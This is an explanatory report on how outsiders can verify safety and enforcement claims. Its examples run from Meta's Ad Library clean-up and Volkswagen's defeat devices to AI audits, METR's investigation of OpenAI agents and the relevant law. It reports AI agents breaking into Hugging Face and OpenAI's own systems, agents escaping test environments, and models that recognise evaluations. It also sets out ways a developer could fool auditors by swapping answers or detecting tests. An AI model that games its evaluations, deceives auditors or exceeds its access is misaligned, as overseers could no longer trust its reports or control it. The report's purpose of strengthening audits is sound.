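Anyone can use Meta's public Ad Library to search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements. Citing internal documents, a December 2025 Reuters investigation, also published by Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), reported that Meta feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue in lost advertising.

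Meta's staff realised that the regulators were treating the library as a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, and wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification. The ministry responsible declined to comment, so it is unclear how much the cleaner search results influenced that decision.

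Meta then extended the practice to other countries, with a list of keywords for each one "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Reuters reported that the tactic became part of a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in the United States, Europe, India and elsewhere. Meta disputes this reading of the document, according to The Blaze.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads, and he argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. The company had deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so they couldn't defraud anyone else. But Stone did not mention that the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all the ads.

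Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads, and regulators find 500 of them with keyword searches. If the company deletes 480 of those, the regulators see a drop of 96%, which is twenty times the actual drop of 4.8%. The ads that regulators find also aren't necessarily the ones that reach the most victims, because most users see ads in their feeds and never search the ad library.

Meta also changed the library so that searches now show only active ads by default, which hides the ads Meta has already blocked. A regulator who compared the number of results before and after the change could have seen a drop even if just as many scams were still running.

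Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. This is better evidence, because cleaning up a regulator's search results has little direct effect on how many users complain. However, the number of reports also depends on how easily users can report an ad. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), published on December 3, calls Meta's tools for reporting scam ads inadequate and says that millions of these ads were shown billions of times in the EU. It also says that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessment reports, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% fall. Both statements could still be true, because Stone's figure covers a single year and isn't limited to the EU. The findings are preliminary, so Meta can still contest them, and the announcement doesn't mention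 the search clean-up.

Regulators could detect this kind of clean-up with a secret second list of keywords. They might write 200 keywords, split them at random into two lists of 100, and search for only one list every week. After three months they would search for both. If the weekly keywords turned up 5 scam ads and the secret ones 150, the company had probably aimed its clean-up at the regulators' searches. The secret list would also give a better picture of how common scam ads were on the platform, but only once, because Meta's systems now recheck every ad that appears in a new search. The regulators would have to save the first results and write new keywords for the next round.

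### Volkswagen on the road

A company that can recognise a test while it is happening doesn't have to prepare for it beforehand. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes software in about 590,000 diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while they lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), neither carmakers' routine tests of cars already in use nor the EPA's own laboratory tests had shown a problem. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the software would have detected those too.

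Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy when they drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that two of the three were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today (2015). The third car, a BMW, was able to meet the standard, so road conditions alone didn't explain the excess. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by the university's team, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

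The road tests did not show why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that it said a recall would fix, and regulators had to investigate further to establish that the software was recognising tests. Similarly, if a chatbot blocks more requests from invited testers than from covert ones, the difference shows unequal treatment but not whether anyone intended it.

### Whether an answer is genuine

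AI developers have more opportunities than carmakers to treat a test differently, because every request passes through their own servers. They could apply a stricter filter to a tester's account, send its requests to another model or change individual answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who has only an official test channel can't detect a company that answers from a well-behaved substitute model, because the answers would look the same if the real product behaved that well. The paper cites the European elections of 2024, when researchers found large discrepancies between the data from TikTok's official channel and the data shown in its public interface.

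A company may need to change very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate this for fairness audits, which compare how often a model gives two groups of people a favourable answer. In an audit with 400 queries, split equally between the groups, changing two answers can hide a difference of one percentage point. A similar calculation works for block rates:

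answers to change = (true failure rate − highest failure rate that passes) × number of requests

If a safeguard fails on 3% of 400 requests and the pass mark is 2%, the developer has to change only four answers.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) compares how much three things would help an auditor notice such changes: access to a model's internals, more queries (which it calls data) and more computing power.

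For their manipulation experiment, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers that each take five numbers and answer yes or no. An honest developer reports the classifier's real response to the auditor's query, while a dishonest one reports its response to a different input. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They then trained a detector to distinguish real responses from swapped ones and tested it on classifiers not used in its training.

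When the detector saw only the classifier's yes or no, its AUC was about 0.50, the same as random guessing, because a bare "no" contains no trace of the input that produced it. More queries or computing power did not change this. Seeing the classifier's raw confidence score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing all its internal layers added about another 0.11, bringing it to roughly 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and more computing power rarely helped. Access to internals mattered most, but even with full access the detector made many mistakes.

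For estimating fairness, data and computing power mattered more than access to internals. Additional queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was reasonably large, and more computing power reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's answers, so an auditor mainly needs enough answers. A block rate is also an average of outcomes. This suggests that testers who want a more precise block rate should ask for more test cases before they ask for internals, though more cases don't help if the answers aren't genuine.

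The classifiers in the manipulation experiment have fewer than 1,000 adjustable numbers each, compared with billions in a large language model, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. Goyal and colleagues tested four language models in a separate experiment, but they were looking for lies in the models' replies. Access to a single internal layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. Detectors of swapped answers might also do much worse on a trick they were not trained on.

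Auditors who can't see the internals can also use an ordinary account to ask the public product the same question, which shows roughly what the chatbot would really say. The detector failed on bare answers because it had no record of what the classifier would really have said.

Even if a company doesn't change its system's answers for testers, those answers may come from a different version than the one being verified. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter within two months of launch. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

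### Remedies and their costs

Testers can keep the timing secret. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told carmakers it might test any vehicle under conditions expected in normal use, Fortune (2015) reported. An official told reporters that the agency would not reveal what the tests were, adding "They don't need to know," according to Good Morning America. The EPA warned carmakers that approvals would take longer as a result.

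An auditor's contract could allow unannounced tests on any day within six months. A developer that wanted to look strict would then have to keep its strictest settings on for the whole period, and ordinary users would get them too. But a surprise test might coincide with an outage or a faulty update, so auditors need to test on several dates, which makes the work more expensive.

Keeping the timing secret doesn't help if the developer recognises the accounts. Anthropic detects fraudulent networks partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and 400 test accounts that share one university credit card would look similar. Testers need separate payment methods and internet connections, as well as the varied account histories that a good covert test already requires. If 200 of the accounts need a $20 monthly subscription for three months, the subscriptions alone cost $12,000.

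A developer can train its filters on old test cases, and testing with new ones can reveal whether it has. Suppose a developer blocks 80% of the tasks in the first round. In the second round, it blocks 98% of the same tasks but still only 80% of new ones. The developer has improved its results on the old tasks without improving protection against similar requests. Each round therefore needs new tasks, written and checked by specialists, that are as difficult as the old ones. Testers can keep the difficulty similar by writing one large pool of tasks at the start and drawing from it at random for each round.

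Fresh cases should also resemble what real users write. Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming aware of when they are being evaluated, so a model might behave differently in a test even if no one at the developer arranged it.

When an audit needs the company's cooperation, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test cases in a larger set. The company answers, say, 2,000 queries and commits to its answers with a cryptographic digest, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers by a method that doesn't reveal which ones. Some of these are checks, queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from the public product. The chance of catching a company that changes answers is:

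chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers changed)ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of checks and *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check. In the fairness example, the company changes 2 of 400 answers. With 20 checks and *q* = 0.8, the auditor has about an 8% chance of catching it. If the 400 queries are hidden among 2,000, the company needs 220 changes for a 95% chance of passing, according to the paper's formula, and the chance of detection rises to 84%. But the formula is conservative, so the company could probably pass with fewer changes and a lower risk of detection. The cryptography takes little computing time, but the company has to answer five times as many queries. It could also use a stricter model to answer all 2,000, which only the checks would expose.

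Auditors can look for special treatment directly by sending the same tasks through an announced account and an unannounced one. Suppose they do this with 200 forbidden requests:

| | Unannounced account: blocked | Unannounced account: answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced account: blocked** | 158 | 24 |
| **Announced account: answered** | 6 | 12 |

The developer blocked 91% of the requests from the announced account and 82% of those from the other. Chatbots don't always respond to the same request in the same way, so some disagreement between the accounts is normal. But if the developer treated both accounts alike, the 30 disagreements should divide about evenly. They split 24 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 comparisons.

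This calculation doesn't use the developer's estimate of how much its answers normally vary. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company can influence such an estimate, it can pass off its manipulation as ordinary variation. In their simulation, auditors used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons with an independent source and detected manipulation 70% of the time.

The comparison doubles the number of requests and shows the developer every task. Auditors should send both copies at about the same time, in random order, so that an update between them isn't mistaken for special treatment. They also must check whether the announced account has different settings for a legitimate reason, such as a research programme with looser filters.

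Digitally signed records could show whether both accounts got the same version. The developer would supply a record with each answer, listing the time, the model, the filters and their settings. It could identify versions by code to avoid helping attackers find a weaker one. The developer would have to build and maintain this system, and even with codes, the records would reveal how often it changes its filters.

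A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Secure hardware could confirm which program ran, although auditors would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs could confirm it without revealing the model, but Godinot and colleagues warn that they can require a lot of extra computing. Even without either method, signing a false record is risky for the developer, because a regulator or court that later obtains the internal logs can compare them with the record.

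## What an auditor's opinion covers

Few people who read an enforcement rate see the logs behind it, but an auditor can inspect them and publish an assurance opinion. This is a formal conclusion on whether a company's statement is fairly made according to stated criteria. Accountants have long given such opinions on financial statements, and in 2022 the accounting firm EY gave one on Meta's enforcement statistics.

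### The parts of an opinion

Suppose a developer wants an auditor's opinion on its claim that its filters stopped 92% of the conversations in which a user asked for help evading DNA screening. Management puts the claim in writing and takes responsibility for it, and the auditors judge the figure but do not produce it.

Auditors judge a developer's claim against criteria, which are rules that define what counts as a violation, which period the claimed figure covers and how to calculate it. Where no public standard exists, the developer usually writes the criteria itself.

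The auditors then gather evidence by recalculating the figure, testing whether the records are complete and interviewing staff. Their conclusion gives one of two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", they do enough work to state that the claim is right in all material respects, meaning it has no error large enough to change a reader's decision. For "limited assurance", they do less work and state only that they found no sign of such an error.

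An opinion can answer up to three different questions about the 92%:

| Question | What the auditors would do |
|---|---|
| Did the developer calculate the figure as described? | Recount the log and repeat the division |
| Do the controls work, meaning the procedures that prevent or catch mistakes in the figure? | Check that every blocked conversation reaches the log and that nobody can edit it unnoticed |
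| Does the figure measure what readers take it to mean? | Look for violations that the log doesn't contain |

Suppose the criteria count a conversation as a violation only if the developer's monitoring flagged it and staff confirmed it. There were 1,000 violations, and the filters stopped 920 of them. The auditors recount the log, test the controls and give a favourable opinion. If the monitoring missed another 1,000 conversations involving misuse, the filters stopped only 920 out of 2,000, or 46%. The opinion would still be correct, because the criteria exclude conversations that were never flagged.

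### EY's examination of Meta

When Facebook invited auditors to bid for the job of checking its enforcement figures, Sarang (2020) wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that "no company should grade its own homework." Facebook chose EY in May 2021 and published the result a year later. EY examined the figures for October to December 2021.

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* contains the company's statement and EY's opinion. Meta asserted that its controls were suitably designed and operating at the end of December, and that it had calculated the quarter's metrics according to its specified criteria. The metrics, which covered 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, were prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored content. EY gave reasonable assurance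 that both assertions were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

The auditor's opinion covers calculation and controls. As one control, Meta computed each metric at least twice, with separate software, and investigated any difference above 0.1%. That is a good way to catch programming errors. But if both programs use the same labels, and a reviewer has mislabeled a threat as a joke, both will repeat the mistake.

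EY did not examine the labels, and it stated that it gave no assurance about Meta's policies or about how Meta identified, labelled and acted on violating content. It also warned that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results. The opinion does not establish whether Facebook finds most hate speech.

It is also not entirely clear which criteria EY used. Meta's assertion refers to criteria in an appendix, but EY says that the appendix describing the metrics is not part of the assertion and that EY did not examine it. EY most likely relied on the one- or two-sentence definitions in the assertion itself. One of these describes the proactive rate as "an indicator of how effectively we detected violations", and the rate is misleading when interpreted that way. EY's conclusion about the calculation does not show that this interpretation is correct.

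The appendix shows how much the definitions can affect the figures. Facebook counts a removed post with four photos as five pieces of content, the post and each photo, while Instagram counts it as one. If a user reports a Facebook page and Meta's reviewers then find a forbidden post on it, Meta counts the post as found proactively unless someone had reported that particular post. Many readers would say that the user's report led Meta to the post.

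EY's finding is compatible with the leaked estimates that Facebook removed only a few percent of hate speech. In the quarter EY examined, Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech and found 95.9% of them before a user reported them. Those 17.4 million could have been 90% of about 19 million pieces posted, or 5% of about 350 million. EY could have confirmed both of Facebook's figures in either case, because neither figure depends on how much hate speech Facebook missed. The leaked estimates also cover earlier periods and often measure views rather than posts, so EY's opinion neither supports nor refutes them.

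### What Facebook asked the academics

In 2018, four years before EY's opinion, Facebook asked a different group, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, whether its metrics were meaningful. The group published its report in 2019. Its members were experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance, according to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), and Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University chaired it. The members were not Facebook employees, but the company paid them, as Princeton's school of public affairs disclosed (Princeton SPIA, 2019).

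Facebook gave the group confidential details of how it sampled and labelled content. According to Facebook, the group considered the mix of automated and human review appropriate for a platform of that size, and found the metrics reasonable and in line with best practice. It also judged Facebook's system for checking its reviewers' accuracy well designed, if Facebook carried it out as described.

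That last condition matters because the academics were assessing a design and judged the labelling system largely from a description. EY later tested whether Meta's measurement procedures worked in practice, but it excluded the labelling. Facebook's summary doesn't mention anyone outside the company relabelling a sample of posts, which would be needed to estimate the missed violations.

The group noticed the gap. It compared prevalence to police statistics on crime victims, and pointed out that criminologists also estimate how many crimes the police never hear about and how many people commit them. It recommended that Facebook publish similar figures. An estimate of undetected violations would make it possible to calculate a catch rate, and a count of offenders would show how many people are behind the banned accounts. Facebook responded by adding figures on appeals and restored content,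 which cover only the violations it had acted on.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

No accounting standard covers how an auditor should judge an AI developer's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system for the most advanced developers. Auditors would get access to confidential information, verify the company's safety and security claims, and publish their conclusions with one of four "AI Assurance Levels". Several of the authors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could gain business from such audits.

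At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system. They can switch its filters on and off, but they rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, they spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. They also check that the version they examine is the one customers use. At the third level, they stay for years and may examine any part of the company. At the highest level, they use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections to detect deception.

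The proposal doesn't apply the levels to enforcement rates. For the claim that filters stopped 92% of DNA-screening requests, they would support roughly these conclusions:

| Level | Estimated cost | What the auditors could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | $300,000–$600,000 | The filters stopped about 92% of our own test requests, on the version the company gave us |
| 2. Moderate | $1 million or more | We repeated a sample of the company's tests on the system customers use, and found no sign that it had published only its best results |
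| 3. High | Several million dollars a year | We can check the figure against records from every product, and would probably notice if the company weakened a filter |
| 4. Very high | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company had tried to deceive us |

The authors thought the first level was already achievable and the second would be by mid-2026. They considered the two highest levels out of reach at the time, but thought they might become achievable in early and late 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra resemble the first level, since OpenAI supplied several versions, some without filters.

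A higher level makes the evidence more likely to be genuine, but it doesn't make up for a small sample. If auditors find no misuse in a sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations, they can rule out the same rate of missed misuse whether they have spent three weeks at the company or three years. The typical access that the proposal lists for the first two levels also doesn't include customers' conversations. Auditors at those levels could test the filters with their own requests, but they would have to negotiate access to the logs separately to estimate a catch rate for real users.

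Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Auditors may examine only the best-protected product. Those who looked only at Claude's public app in 2025 would have missed the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biology filters were off. A company may also change a filter after the auditors leave. They propose that each opinion list the assumptions it depends on and be withdrawn automatically when one of them no longer holds. Under that rule, an opinion on Claude Fable 5's biology filter from July 2026 would have lapsed in August, when Anthropic loosened the filter.

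### What the companies have promised

Developers describe how they manage severe risks in documents called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only what companies promise in these documents, and a company might do more than it promises, or less.

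The scores were especially low for outside checks on misuse safeguards. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described a way for outsiders to verify that these measures work well enough, and both scored 25% because they left themselves free to decide whether to use it. All twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August its framework said only that it might show such experts unredacted versions of its publications.

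Anthropic scored 75% for external audits because it had committed to an outside review about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", a limit Anthropic kept when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. The reviewers could confirm, for example, that Anthropic published its risk reports on time, but they would not have to check whether a filter described in those reports misses half of the requests it should block.

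The same policy provides for a separate external review of substance. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted risk report and publish their opinion of its reasoning, its conclusions about risk and Anthropic's reasons for redacting the public version. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions keep outside readers from judging the report's conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. That condition depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic announced in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can decide that the second condition applies. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, according to Anthropic (2026).

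Such a review could examine a claim about biological misuse, since risk reports must discuss how effective the safeguards are. But the reviewers would judge Anthropic's argument and the evidence in the report. The policy doesn't give them the right to sample the logs themselves.

### Six days at OpenAI

The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents shows what terms an outside investigator can get. After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

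The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own computers. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope, so the investigation did not test OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, though the researchers said it seemed likely that filters for hacking would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

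The researchers depended on OpenAI for data. It first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which they already had. To check for gaps, the researchers drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each had been written. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. An auditor of enforcement records could similarly draw conversations at random from billing records and check that each appears in the log.

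The transcripts were too long to read, so the researchers had AI agents analyse most of them. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Auditors who use AI to read millions of conversations will have the same problem if the audited company supplies the AI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. That statement is useful because readers learn how much the redactions matter without seeing what was removed.

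Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigation ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. The researchers learned far more than they could have from outside, but OpenAI decided which subjects they could investigate.

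### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Auditors who depend on a company for money or future access have a reason to be gentle with it. The arrangements so far differ on all three points:

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What they received | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY's examination | Meta, after inviting bids | A commercial contract with Meta | Meta published the report |
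| Advisory group | Facebook | Payment from Facebook | The group released its own report |
| METR's investigation | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Not specified in the policy | The reviewers, except for confidential information |

METR does not accept payment for such work, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models during the six days. It could not have analysed the transcripts in that time without the models.

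Wijk and colleagues describe another pressure that a ban on fees would not remove. METR needs good relationships with developers, and a harsh report could discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. The researchers say this pressure affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

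Anthropic's policy is meant to address both problems. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Reviewers are allowed to publish concerns about how the company treated them. These are strong rules for a voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic can change its policy, and its executives and board did so several times in 2026.

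Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose standard contracts, so that a company can't choose an auditor for its mild terms, and a body to inspect auditors. The United States created such a body for financial auditors in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies that had passed their audits.

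### What the law can compel

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A company that refuses access or gives the Commission misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

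Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. They can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's code of practice, under which they submit their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission could therefore ask a developer for the evidence behind a claimed block rate. But the AI Act doesn't require developers to publish such rates, and it doesn't specifically mention customers' conversations. To obtain a sample of those conversations, the Commission would have to show that it needs them and comply with data protection law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies' agents had got out of test environments.

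The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. These are services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks compliance with the act's duties, including transparency reporting, and the platform must publish the report. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit.

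Most chatbots do not clearly fit the act's definitions, which lawmakers wrote for services that publish users' content or search the web. Grok is the clearest exception, because it is built into X, a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. ChatGPT could qualify through its search function, for which OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025. But a service must hire an auditor only after the Commission designates it, and an audit of ChatGPT's search function would not necessarily cover its other uses.

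California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require audits; the legislature removed that requirement from an earlier draft. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider" an outside test is much harder to break than a promise to have one done, so the law gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

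SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This could cover a false claim about how often a model blocks requests about biological weapons, but probably not one about requests involving fraud or harassment. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, but the law defines these narrowly. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that arise outside an evaluation.

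American consumer protection law applies to a wider range of claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the Commission, unlike outside testers, can demand the evidence behind a percentage without first proving the true rate.

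One of the Commission's cases closely resembles a dispute over a block rate. In 2025 it accused Workado of misleadingly advertising that its software could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the complaint, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text, because Workado had built it to classify academic writing. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. A claim of 98% accuracy is specific enough to test. A regulator would find it much harder to disprove a developer's claim that its safeguards are its "most robust yet".

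In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, and had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena doesn't mean that a company broke the law, and the documents may never become public. States can enforce similar laws, as New Mexico did against Meta.

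These laws are of limited use for verification. A claim in a technical report for governments and researchers may not influence any consumer's decision. An investigation can take years, and the developer may replace the safeguard several times in that period.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict auditors. A filter's rules and thresholds cost money to develop and could help a competitor. An attacker who learned them would also know how far to rephrase a request before it passes. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even ordinary access to a model to extract its training data or train a rival model on its answers. Access to the model's internals is riskier, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards.

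Privacy is a separate problem, since customers have not agreed to let an accounting firm read their conversations. An auditor who works for several developers could also pass one company's methods to another, even unintentionally.

Other industries have ways to reduce these risks. Before a merger, for example, companies often let a small separate team read confidential documents in a closed system and report only its conclusions. AI auditors could work in a similar way on the developer's premises, as METR's researchers did. Software can also let each side hide its material from the other. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this approach by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which has so far involved only small systems that customers don't use.

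Security concerns justify limiting what auditors publish more than limiting what they examine. An attacker learns little from being told that auditors read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found two violations. Publishing the two conversations, or the scores the filter gave them, would be much riskier. Security is therefore a weaker reason for a developer to withhold the sample size and the definition of a violation than to withhold the filter's settings.

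Auditors also need to tell readers when a developer's refusal to provide evidence has affected their work. If financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, their standards require them to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI developers. A company that withheld its logs without a good reason could then not get a favourable opinion on its catch rate.
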